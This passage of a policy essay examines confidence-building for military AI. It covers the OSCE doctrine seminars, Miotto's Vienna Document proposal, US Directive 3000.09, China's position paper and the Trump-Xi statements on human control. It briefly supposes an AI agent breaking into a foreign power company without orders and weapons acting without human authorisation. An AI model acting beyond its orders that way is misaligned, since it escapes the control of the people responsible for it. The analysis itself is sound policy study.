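Historians and publishers tend to be more interested in broken promises and secret plans than in governments that did what they said. Suppose governments made 100 declarations and kept 90 of them. If historians wrote about eight of the ten broken ones and nine of the 90 that were kept, nearly half of the published cases would be broken promises, although the true rate was one in ten. The four cases here are among the best known, so they have the same bias and can't show how often governments break their declarations.

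The surviving documents are not a fair sample either. According to the German parliament's survey, Moscow demanded its operational plans back from its allies after the Cold War, and no originals are publicly available today. The plan from Prague is an exception from the 1960s, but the loss is serious for the 1980s, when the no-first-use pledge was in force. The intelligence arm of East Germany's security service destroyed most of its files and kept some of the rest as a "trophy case". Former officers, who have reputations to protect, have filled some of the gaps from memory.

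Far more is known about Soviet war plans than about NATO's, mostly because the Warsaw Pact and its member governments collapsed, while NATO's governments survived and still decide what to release. According to the Wilson Center, when the 1964 plan was published, it was the more recent of only two such war plans from either alliance ever to have become public. This uneven record probably makes Western declarations look more consistent with Western plans than they were.

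## The record of military doctrine seminars in Europe since 1990

Senior officers from NATO and the Warsaw Pact first met to explain their doctrines to each other in January 1990. European states, the United States and Canada have held seven more such seminars since. These seminars are the closest precedent for a declaration of AI doctrine, because each army describes how it would use its forces and officers from rival armies can question that description.

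### How a seminar works

States revised the Vienna Document several times after 1990, and the current version dates from 2011. Under its chapter on defence planning, each state tells the others every year about its defence policy, doctrine and budget, and its plans for the size, training and equipment of its forces. Any state can ask another to clarify what it sent. The same chapter encourages but doesn't oblige states to hold doctrine seminars.

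The chair of the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE's body for military matters, invites chiefs of defence, other senior officials and academics, and picks the speakers from governments' nominees. Under the OSCE's published rules for 2021, the main speakers had up to fifteen minutes each, panellists five and anyone else three. The organisers discouraged delegations from reading prepared statements. Nobody had to answer a question, and no inspection followed to check the answers. The official summary usually refers to "one participating State" without naming the country.

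Alongside the seminars, states inspected each other's forces. General Tom Middendorp, the Dutch chief of defence, told the 2016 seminar that states carried out about 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year. According to the OSCE's text of his speech, Dutch inspectors had gone to the Russian side of the border with Ukraine in 2015, and Russian inspectors had visited the Estonian forces.

The countable measures had gaps too. A state had to accept only three inspections a year, and the OSCE noted in 2010 that the deployments before the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia were too small to require inviting observers. Middendorp complained that Russia was training tens of thousands of soldiers in unannounced "snap" exercises. Officers at a doctrine seminar can at least ask about activity below a threshold, since they are there to discuss what the forces are for.

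### Partnership in the 1990s

The United States sent General Colin Powell, its most senior officer, to give the first American presentation in 1990, and the Soviet chief of the general staff also spoke. In a statement archived by The American Presidency Project, the White House linked the seminar to the revolutions of the previous six months and said the aim was to start a dialogue among military experts about a stable European security order.

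The participants in the first seminar said in the Vienna Document of November 1990 that they were "encouraged by the course of these discussions", and they agreed to hold a second the following spring. They did not hold a third until nearly seven years after that, a period that included most of the wars in the former Yugoslavia.

About 350 representatives of 54 states, including more than 30 chiefs of staff, attended the third seminar in January 1998. According to the OSCE's press release, one delegation spoke of "an era of partnership". The officers discussed their joint peacekeeping in Bosnia and the cooperation agreement that NATO and Russia had signed the year before, and they found the seminar useful for reforming their own armed forces. An organiser's press release will naturally be positive, but there were good reasons for optimism. Seminars followed in 2001, 2006 and 2011, according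 to BelTA's *Belarus attends OSCE High-Level Military Doctrine Seminar* (2016).

### A Russian general takes questions

Russia still sent a senior officer to the OSCE's military doctrine seminar in February 2016, after it had annexed Crimea and almost two years into the war in eastern Ukraine. He was Lieutenant General A. Tretiyak, an adviser to the chief of the general staff. The OSCE's summary does not name the speakers, but the order of speakers on the agenda shows which remarks were his.

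Tretiyak said that Russian military doctrine had not changed in recent years, but Russia had issued a revised doctrine in December 2014, which kept the same conditions for using nuclear weapons. He named NATO's approach to Russia's borders and American missile defence as threats. He also said that Russia would use force only after exhausting non-violent means, and that it was trying to stop the conflict in Ukraine from becoming international. A delegation, evidently Ukraine's, replied that Russia had sent soldiers and sophisticated weapons into its country.

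Tretiyak's answers to questions revealed very little. The moderator asked whether Russia might return to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which had limited tanks, artillery and aircraft across the continent. Tretiyak said this was possible in theory but unnecessary. When another delegation asked why Russia would not work on updating the Vienna Document, he said the conditions were wrong. A third questioner asked why the states with peacekeepers in an old, quiet conflict would not discuss changing the mission, and he suggested asking diplomats.

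The Americans were not much more forthcoming. Asked whether rotating troops through eastern Europe would violate NATO's 1997 agreement with Russia, their general said the rotations were fully consistent with it. Someone asked Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state for arms control, about American nuclear doctrine. The summary records no answer, only a remark that discussing new military technologies would be a good way to improve transparency.

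Listeners heard an officer close to the top of the other side's military say what that side feared. The moderator heard "two competing narratives" about who had caused the crisis. But Moscow had been making the same complaints in public for years, so a well-read analyst would have learned little from hearing them again in Vienna.

### An empty chair in 2021

Austria thought five years was too long to wait between seminars and hosted smaller meetings on doctrine in 2017 and 2019. The eighth full seminar took place on 9 and 10 February 2021, online because of the pandemic, and around 350 people attended, according to the OSCE. The Russian defence ministry declined to take part, citing "unfriendly policies of the West". The Moscow Times' *Russia Snubs European Security Panel in 30-Year First* (2021) reported this as the first such refusal.

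Russia attended the meeting, but the most senior Russian present was Konstantin Gavrilov, head of its arms control delegation in Vienna, the journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2021) reported in *In Historical First, Russian High-Level Delegates Absent from OSCE Military Doctrine Seminar*. He complained about NATO flights, ships and exercises near Russia. Russia had also objected that other states used the seminars for "monologues of an anti-Russian nature" and that the agenda had spread beyond doctrine to subjects such as disinformation and AI. Alexander Graef, a researcher in Hamburg, told Liechtenstein that the absence of high-level delegates was a "carefully prepared political signal".

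Ukraine gave the clearest warning at the seminar. The Ukrainian news site Apostrophe (2021) reported that the country's delegate, Igor Lossovsky, presented the first White Paper from Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, which named Russia as the main external threat. According to the OSCE's summary, the delegate added that aggression had continued in Europe despite arms control documents and "peaceful doctrines", and asked how to change an aggressor's behaviour. A speaker answered that co-operation was key. The summary names neither Ukraine nor Russia in this exchange.

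Russia invaded Ukraine a year after the 2021 seminar. *The OSCE Forum for Security Co-operation (FSC)* (Simonet, 2022) is a history of the forum that runs the seminars. In its foreword, Florian Raunig, Austria's ambassador to the OSCE, wrote that established instruments of security cooperation had come into question or were "paralyzed due to the lack of political will". The panellists in 2021 had said they dreaded what the next seminar would have to discuss. That seminar, the ninth, was due in 2026 but does not appear to have taken place.

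The forum still meets. In the UK government's June statement, *OSCE remains vital to tell truths and hold each other to account* (2026), British diplomats said they looked forward to chairing the forum from September and listed holding Russia to account among their priorities. That may be a good use of the forum, but it is very different from exchanging doctrine.

### Did the seminars change anything?

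The early seminars look successful mainly because so much else was going well. Gorbachev had announced his troop withdrawals more than a year before the first seminar met in Vienna. JPRS (1990), a digest of foreign news translated by the US government, lists reports from the weeks of that seminar on cuts to the Hungarian army and on talks, set for 1 February, about withdrawing Soviet troops from Hungary. The CFE treaty followed in November.

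Nobody can observe what would have happened without the doctrine seminars. The OSCE's 2010 article gives the CFE treaty and the Vienna Document much of the credit for outside powers' restraint during the Yugoslav wars, on the grounds that the agreements had restricted military options. It doesn't mention the seminars.

The later seminars allow a rough test of whether doctrine talks improve relations by themselves, because the format changed little after 1998 while relations got much worse. They show no sign of such an effect. The tone of each seminar followed the politics of its time, and Russia attacked another participating state within three years after three of the last four seminars, those of 2006, 2011 and 2021.

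The seminars may still have been useful. One might have stopped a smaller incident from escalating, which the record would not show. But confidence-building measures are best at preventing wars that start from a misreading, and Russia did not invade Ukraine by mistake. A state that wants to know whether its rival is planning a deliberate attack needs more than seminars.

Regular seminars give states a baseline, because once a general has described a policy to his rivals, they can compare it with what his country does next. In 2021 a delegate, almost certainly Gavrilov, proposed that states move large exercises back into the interior of their countries. Two months later Russian forces were gathering near Ukraine. Russia had broken no promise, since nobody had accepted the proposal, but the contrast gave other governments something specific to ask about.

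The baseline would be more useful if the public record were clearer. Readers can use the agenda to match the main speakers to their remarks, but comments from the floor are often anonymous, and a state that contradicts an anonymous remark faces almost no consequences. The comparison also requires visible conduct, and troop movements are easier to observe than AI software.

Supporters also hope that officers will learn to use terms in the same way. At the 2021 session on deterrence, a British brigadier defined the term, and the organisers asked how states could tell a defensive change in doctrine from an aggressive one. The speakers recommended openness about exercises and the Vienna Document's observation visits and inspections. So even the officers explaining doctrine relied on inspectors to make it believable. A common vocabulary also does not resolve every disagreement. In 2016, Tretiyak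 and the American general both understood what a rotating deployment was but disagreed about whether it was a threat.

Personal contact is probably worth more, given how heavily leaders of the 1930s and 1980s relied on their impressions of one another. The 2016 seminar included an informal evening and a museum reception, where a chief of staff could get to know the person he might have to call about a stray aircraft. But such contact tends to disappear when it is most needed. In April 2014 Russia pulled out of a meeting of the OSCE's main council because its ambassador saw no point in explaining military activity near Ukraine (UPI, 2014). Russia returned for the 2016 seminar but did not send its generals in 2021.

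### Miotto's proposal for military AI

A speaker at the 2021 seminar, apparently a Swiss general judging by the order of the agenda, argued that states can no longer learn enough about one another's complex, connected forces by counting weapons. He wanted a more qualitative exchange "with verifiable transparency". The OSCE's secretary general, Helga Schmid, had advised the same seminar to start with easier subjects and leave aside technologies for which verification was "still in [its] infancy". Military AI is hard to assess by counting weapons, and methods for verifying it are also at an early stage.

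Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, tries to satisfy both by setting the software aside. Besides expecting states to keep it secret, he doubts that inspectors would know how to test it. His proposal therefore reuses the parts of the Vienna Document that deal with plans, incidents and equipment:

- In the annual exchange on defence planning, states would add what they spend on military AI, which weapons they are fitting with it and any new doctrine for its use, and would discuss these at the doctrine seminar.
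- If an AI-guided weapon caused a dangerous incident, the state that owned it would explain through an established point of contact, and states would pool details of such incidents on the OSCE's existing communications network.
- A state that fielded a new type of AI-equipped weapon would demonstrate it to the others, for instance by showing an armoured vehicle finding its own way across a training ground.

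He doesn't expect states to amend the Vienna Document while Russia is at war with Ukraine, so these steps would be voluntary, and countries outside Europe could copy them. The forum and the OSCE's parliamentary assembly already held formal talks on military AI between 2019 and 2021, though by 2021 Russia was complaining about the subject.

The incident measure is the strongest of these. A government whose drone has crossed a border by accident badly wants to be believed, and its neighbour wants to avoid a war over a software fault. But a government that sent the drone to spy would also call it an accident. The explanation is more credible if the owner has said beforehand how its drones behave when they fail.

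Demonstrations are weaker. The Vienna Document requires one when a state introduces a new type of major weapon, which used to mean new hardware. An army can now give an old vehicle new behaviour with a software update, and the rule does not clearly require it to demonstrate the change. Visitors would also see only what their hosts chose to show. Miotto accepts that demonstrations would be limited in scope but thinks they would give some insight into how a state means to use AI. That seems too hopeful for a system that selects targets, though fair for a navigation system.

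Miotto covers AI only where it improves the tanks, aircraft and other equipment that the Vienna Document already lists, so he excludes warships and nuclear command systems. He had practical reasons for this, but a rival would worry more about nuclear command than about almost anything on the list.

### What an AI doctrine seminar would have to cover

Chiefs of staff could spend two days agreeing that humans should stay responsible for AI and still learn nothing. Their statements would be useful only if they were specific enough for later events to contradict them. The invented examples below involve an army that patrols its border with armed drones.

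| Subject | A useful statement | What a rival should ask | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation of decisions | A drone may choose its route, but only an officer may release a weapon | What happens if the drone loses contact with its base? | A drone fires while its radio link is jammed |
| Testing before fielding | Every software update passes the same trials as the original | Who can waive the trials in a crisis? | Drones in the field change their behaviour overnight |
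| Response to malfunction | A lost drone broadcasts its identity and turns for home | Who will call us, and how quickly? | A "lost" drone silently circles an air base |
| Private suppliers | Only the army can install or disable software | Can the company change the model remotely? | The company cuts off service during a dispute |

Delegation is the subject closest to traditional doctrine, and generals would find it the easiest to discuss. But an honest answer could be dangerous. If an army admits that its drones cannot fire without a radio link, its enemy learns that jamming the link would stop them from firing. The army might therefore describe only its peacetime rule, which would still help a neighbour watching a patrol but would reveal little about what the drones would do in a war.

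Researchers disagree about how far anyone can verify that a military AI system will behave as its designers intended, so a general could describe a system's trials accurately and still be wrong about how it will behave. Officers could usefully concentrate on procedure instead, explaining who signs the approval, what sends a system back for more trials, and whether anyone may skip them. They could do this without revealing the test results, which would show an enemy where the system is weak.

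Malfunction deserves the most time because both sides gain from knowing in advance how a broken drone will behave, which is also why Miotto's incident measure is promising. Suppose the army has declared that a lost drone broadcasts its identity and turns for home. If one crosses the border and does this, the neighbour has grounds to hold its fire. A spy could program drones to imitate the fault, but a drone that announces itself and leaves would gather little intelligence.

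The existing seminars are least prepared for private suppliers. Their rules provide for officers, officials and academics, though the chair may also invite "relevant" institutions and personalities, which could include a company. A supplier's representative would need to attend, because a chief of staff may not know what the firm can change remotely or what its contract lets it refuse to do. Smaller states that bought their AI abroad would have a further problem, because their generals could promise how their own officers would behave but could hardly speak for a foreign company or the government that regulates it.

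An AI seminar would also have to meet far more often than every five years, since the systems officers described at one meeting could be out of service by the next. Vienna may be the wrong place for the most important seminar, one between Chinese and American officers, because China is neither in the OSCE nor one of its partner states. For now, each country has to rely mostly on what the other has published.

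## What US and Chinese government texts on military AI tell the other side

The United States publishes its rules on when a weapon may choose its own targets online. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out how Pentagon staff should develop, approve and use such weapons. China has published less about its own rules. Its main public text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), is a short document on how all countries should behave.

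The US government has also written for foreign readers. At a summit in The Hague in February 2023, it unveiled a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, whose standards other states can endorse. The Declaration isn't legally binding (Lieber Institute, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, 2023). According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), 54 states had endorsed its ten measures by March 2024. China was not among them. In January 2026, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy whose stated aim is "military AI dominance" (Department of War, 2026).

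| Text | Main commitment | Undefined words | Exceptions | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Humans can exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment over force; senior officials review new autonomous weapons | "Appropriate" | Cyber tools, mines and unarmed craft; some defensive weapons skip senior review; urgent waivers | Pentagon officials; a rival only after the weapon acts |
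| Political Declaration, 2023 | Lawful use, oversight, testing and training | "Responsible" | Not legally binding | Mainly the endorsing state itself |
| Pentagon AI strategy, 2026 | Faster adoption of AI across the armed forces | "Dominance" | Hardly applicable, since this is a goal and not a limit | Anyone who follows American military purchases and exercises |
| China's position paper, 2021 | "Relevant" weapons stay under human control; no pursuit of absolute advantage | "Relevant", "human control", "absolute" | None listed, but it addresses all countries and not China in particular | Chinese officials |

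Neither the directive nor China's paper gives a foreign government any way to check compliance.

### What an outsider can learn from Directive 3000.09

Suppose the US Navy sends an uncrewed boat through the Taiwan Strait, and a Chinese analyst uses the directive to work out whether it might open fire on its own. If the boat is unarmed, the directive doesn't apply. If an operator picks each target or a specific group of targets, such as one flotilla, the boat counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If it can pick targets itself once activated, three senior officials must normally approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the navy fields it. But it needs neither review if it selects only "materiel" targets, is defending uncrewed vessels, and has an operator who can step in. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

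The analyst still wouldn't know which of these descriptions fits the boat, because the directive doesn't require the Pentagon to publish its approvals or waivers. The directive refers readers to a separate dictionary for the meaning of "materiel", so a Chinese captain can't tell from the directive alone whether a patrol vessel with sailors aboard would count as materiel.

The central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is no more precise. An officer with two seconds to press a stop button and one with two hours might both be exercising an appropriate level. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for not clearing up such ambiguities when it revised the directive. CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase was unchanged from the 2012 version, and that changing it would have been very significant because American diplomats had made it a centrepiece of their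 position at the United Nations.

The directive also restricts less than people commonly think. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for review, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that it doesn't prohibit the development of any particular weapon and doesn't cover early laboratory work. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it doesn't bind the CIA, which has been actively involved in American drone strikes.

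Software that recommends targets is a larger gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that programs that combine sensor data and choose what to strike should now count as part of the weapon. Under the 2023 definitions, a system that ranks targets for an officer is at most semi-autonomous, as long as the officer keeps control over the choice. This apparently holds even if the officer approves a hundred recommendations an hour. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of any agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and a foreign reader is unlikely to find the term clearer than American specialists do.

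Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, the directive requires reviewers to verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This could reassure a rival, because it makes a lasting malfunction less likely. It could also worry a rival, because reprogramming could make the navy's truthful declaration about its boat out of date within days. The directive requires a new senior review when a change takes an approved weapon substantially outside what officials approved, but Beijing would not see that review either.

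Even so, the directive is useful evidence because the Pentagon wrote it mainly to instruct its own staff. A government that misled its own weapons buyers would have to give them a second, secret set of instructions. A rival can learn from the directive which officials are responsible and which steps they should follow, so it is better evidence of control over weapons than of American intentions.

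### What China's position paper leaves out

China's paper is stricter in its wording. It states that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that countries must make efforts to ensure that humans can suspend them at any time. A weapon that searches an area and picks its own targets would seem to break that rule, whereas an American reviewer might approve it if a commander had set the time and place. But the paper does not define which systems are relevant or how much control is enough, and it does not name an official who must approve anything.

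Almost every clause of the Chinese paper is about what "countries" need to do. If China fielded a weapon that no human could stop, critics could accuse it of hypocrisy, but Chinese diplomats could answer that the paper proposed rules for everyone to adopt. The paper also opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine the sovereignty and territorial security "of other countries". Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so by its own reading an AI-assisted attack on the island would not breach this clause, though such an attack is probably Washington's greatest worry.

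The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed China's paper as "gibberish", while Asia Times more kindly saw an attempt by Beijing to present itself as a responsible power. "Gibberish" is too harsh, because the pledge not to seek "absolute military advantage" has enough meaning that a Chinese general could contradict it in a speech. But it is very hard to catch a government seeking an absolute advantage when every government calls its own weapons defensive, and the paper explicitly allows for "developing advanced weapon systems".

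China has repeated its main points since. *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the United Nations by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called for dialogue and an "open, fair and efficient" framework for governing military AI. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in Geneva that military AI could affect strategic stability and raise the risk of miscalculation, and that weapons should remain under human control. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes no definition of human control from Shen. Five years of consistency shows that the phrase "human control" suits Beijing. That consistency would be stronger evidence of restraint if it had visibly prevented the Chinese military from doing something.

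### Dominance at home, restraint abroad

Both governments sound more ambitious when they write for their own officials. In the January 2026 strategy, as AFCEA quotes it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first warfighting force" and told the military to redesign its tactics as though current AI had existed when officers first devised them. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the Pentagon issued the strategy and two other memoranda on the same day, and pressed for wartime speed in all three.

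President Trump went further in June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It commits the administration to "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which is close to what China's paper asks countries not to seek. But a Chinese reader can also quote the parts that require AI systems to be reliable and controllable and make commanders accountable for lawful use.

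A rival might also ask whether a company that supplies an army's AI can switch it off. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This makes it clearer who is in charge, but it also removes a possible restraint on how the system is used. The Pentagon had already labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the firm refused to drop contract terms that barred using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

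Chinese officials use similar language about their ambitions. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in a government outlet that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

A suspicious reader will give these statements more weight than the diplomatic ones, which is somewhat reasonable. But ministers also talk about dominance to win budgets and speed up slow departments, and wanting the best AI doesn't show that a government plans to attack anyone with it.

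### From the nuclear understanding to "super intelligence"

The leaders' statements are shorter and vaguer than the documents. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the agreement as a precedent for what followed.

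The important word in the 2024 sentence is "decision". An AI system could report an incoming missile, rank the possible replies and recommend one, and a president with four minutes to agree would still have made the decision. The distinction matters because both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to a February 2026 analysis by Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. An outsider would also struggle to detect a breach before a war.

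Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly when Xi visited the White House in September 2026. Before the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related security incidents. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency". After the visit, the two governments published different accounts of what their leaders had agreed.

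| Subject | Chinese readout, as Lonergan quotes it | American readout, as Lonergan quotes it |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November 2026 |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits; jointly prevent misuse | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Human control | "AI must be kept under human control" | Nothing in the quoted passage |
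| Incidents | Nothing in the quoted passage | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" |

The wording suggests that the dialogue had already begun, since one side would "continue" it and the other was scheduling its "next" exchange. Otherwise the two governments differed in emphasis, with Beijing stating a principle and Washington listing arrangements. They also used different names for the technology. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, but a Chinese official who didn't know that might think the channel was only for machines more intelligent than people.

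The channel is the most practical item on either list, for the same reasons that favour Miotto's incident measure. However, the quoted passages don't define an incident. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company without orders, Washington might treat it as a police matter, while Beijing might expect a call within the hour.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then described the agreement in two other ways, saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved".

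These are different promises. If a destroyer's defences automatically shoot down an incoming drone, the crew may have broken an agreement that humans must be involved in every military decision, unless supervising the system counts as involvement. Directive 3000.09 allows supervised defensive systems of this kind, so this broadest version could conflict with existing American policy. The narrowest version covers only major operations, so the crew would not have broken it. It would allow almost anything after a general had ordered the operation to begin.

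AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes no Chinese official and mentions no agreed text. On that evidence, Bessent's account is the only support for the claim that the two leaders agreed. Beijing's statement in September that humans must control AI is consistent with his account, but didn't mention military operations or set a threshold for major ones.

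It is also odd that Bessent, the treasury secretary, described a rule for the armed forces. China handles AI within its Foreign Ministry's arms control department, while the United States divides it among the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. A Chinese diplomat could reasonably ask whether Hegseth had issued any order to that effect.

### How each side reads the other

NSPM-11, a US presidential memorandum, says that competitors use AI and autonomous technology for military purposes "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It doesn't name China, but few readers would think China was excluded. If the phrase does refer to China, US officials gave very little credence to Beijing's promises of human control. However, the sentence may not reflect a considered judgement, since it also helps to justify faster American adoption.

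The same memorandum orders the intelligence agencies to give priority to foreign AI technologies and uses, and to "governance and policies that pose a threat". The instruction to study policies is a notable change from the Cold War, when analysts preferred to judge the Soviet Union by its weapons. But analysts looking for threats will probably pay closer attention to Chen Yixin's article than to Shen Jian's speech.

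Chinese texts suggest a different suspicion, that American talk of safety is partly a way to hold China back. The 2021 paper objects to "overstretching the notion of national security" and to man-made barriers in science, and Chinese officials still argue that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. They could cite Bessent, who defended restrictions on selling chips to China and called Chinese AI models "dangerous" in the same interview in which he praised the agreement on human involvement.

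The two governments may also mean different things by control. Lonergan writes that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. When Chinese officials say that humans must control AI, they may partly mean controlling what chatbots tell Chinese citizens. An American who takes such a statement as a promise only about weapons would be reading too much into it.

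Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, has publicly argued that the United States and China should agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. He doesn't speak for his government. Published commentary in either country can also differ from what officials believe in private, because critics write to attract readers and officials use public statements to gain leverage.

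### What the expert proposals would add

Jiang made his suggestion in *Advancing human control of military AI*, which the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit. In it, he and Melanie Sisson of Brookings made separate Chinese and American proposals. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

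Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. This would fill a gap, because Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber tools and the 2024 understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An attack on a command network could make a government fear that it would soon lose its ability to retaliate, even if humans alone controlled the missiles.

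Jiang would draw red lines against letting AI, on its own, decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare networks. These lists are more useful than a general promise of human control because a victim might be able to see an attack on the things they name.

If Chinese engineers found an intruder in a nuclear command network, they could seldom tell whether a person had authorised the attack or an AI agent had started it on its own. A promise that a human will approve every such attack is therefore almost impossible to check from outside. A promise not to attack those networks at all would be easier to judge, since any attack traced to the other state would break it. Intelligence agencies would like this broader promise much less, because they want to spy on such networks, and spying can look like preparing an attack.

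Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The existing crisis line gives reason for caution. Carla Freeman, of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. Automated systems could exchange many rounds of cyberattacks in that time.

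A hotline would work better if both leaderships agreed in advance on what a duty officer may say without asking permission. "We are investigating and did not order this" would be a good start, and might gain an hour even if the other side doubted it.

### The case for vague texts

Lonergan suggests judging the 2026 arrangements as confidence-building measures, since they have no enforcement or verification and leave the balance of AI power unchanged. By that standard, a vague sentence can help because it gives officials words that both leaders have already accepted. If an American diplomat asks whether a human authorised a Chinese drone's attack, Beijing is less likely to call the question an insult, because it concerns something Beijing has said it wants.

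The wording has also outlasted the Biden administration. Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear decisions in 2024, and under Trump the two governments have since moved towards a broader principle. Trump reversed much of Biden's AI policy, so he was under no obvious pressure to keep this part. Keeping it suggests that both governments see some benefit in it, although it was easy to keep because it requires neither of them to change its behaviour.

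A published standard also makes complaints more effective. A government that objects to a rival's reckless weapon can quote the rival's own words to the countries whose support both sides want, rather than simply criticise it. The Political Declaration could serve this purpose among the states that endorsed it. The version reproduced in beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) calls for military AI to operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control". China never accepted that wording, so Washington would do better to quote Beijing's own paper when complaining about Chinese weapons.

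As with the doctrine seminars, a state can complain only if it can see what its rival does and compare that with a specific promise. If Trump and Xi had published a definition of "major military action", each could have held the other to it. As things stand, either government can approve almost any weapon and still say that a human was involved.

### Reversals and revised doctrine

American policy also changes with the president. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* summarises Biden's national security memorandum on AI as creating governance frameworks and international partnerships. NSPM-11 has since rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from prioritising cautious governance to prioritising speed.

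*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* gives separate assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz. Horowitz, now out of government, found more continuity than change, particularly in the emphasis on a human chain of command. He thought the main difficulty was whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out what it had written. If American specialists disagree about how much a public memorandum changed, analysts in Beijing could easily overestimate or underestimate the change.

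Vinh Nguyen, a former head of responsible AI at the National Security Agency, wants Congress to write the main parts into law, including the revised rules on autonomous weapons. That would make them harder for a later president to reverse. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but that is only an early step towards a law. China's position has been steadier in public, but its leaders could abandon it without a legislature's consent and without telling anyone.

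Patell and Guest warned that revising a doctrine can itself alarm a rival, who may take it as a sign that a new weapon is nearly ready. The strength of that evidence depends on when governments normally revise their rules. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that the Pentagon is about to field a new kind of autonomous weapon. If the Pentagon would rewrite its directive 80% of the time when such a weapon was close, but only 10% of the time otherwise, a rewrite would raise Beijing's estimate to 67%. If the Pentagon rewrote the directive every year regardless, the estimate would stay at 20%.

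Horowitz gave this kind of explanation in 2023, when he told reporters that the Pentagon had reissued the directive because its rules require it to update or cancel directives every ten years. NSPM-11 now requires a review every year, so a revision should be less alarming in itself. Chinese analysts would still study the changes in wording for hints, because the stated reason for the reviews is that AI is improving quickly.

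The directive's current status is less reassuring than a regular update schedule would be. Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026 and gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No public update appears to have followed, so an outsider can't be sure that the 2023 text still describes American practice. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same deadline. Secrecy about particular weapons is normal, but Beijing can infer from the existence of an annex that the public rules may be incomplete, without knowing what they leave out.

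On 30 September, days after Xi's visit, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command could make human responsibility clearer, because Chinese officers would know whose orders governed the drones. It could also look like preparation to use many more of them. The Pentagon could help Beijing judge between these readings by publishing the new directive with an explanation of each change, preferably before the command fields its next weapon.

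## The record of civilian-use claims by Chinese and US developers

Outside suppliers build much of the AI that armed forces use, but neither the Pentagon's directive nor China's position paper covers companies that present their products as civilian. A foreign analyst can test such a claim by looking for military customers. American researchers have done this for Chinese suppliers in some detail. The leading American developers are easier to check because the Pentagon has announced its contracts with them.

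### What military-civil fusion asks of firms

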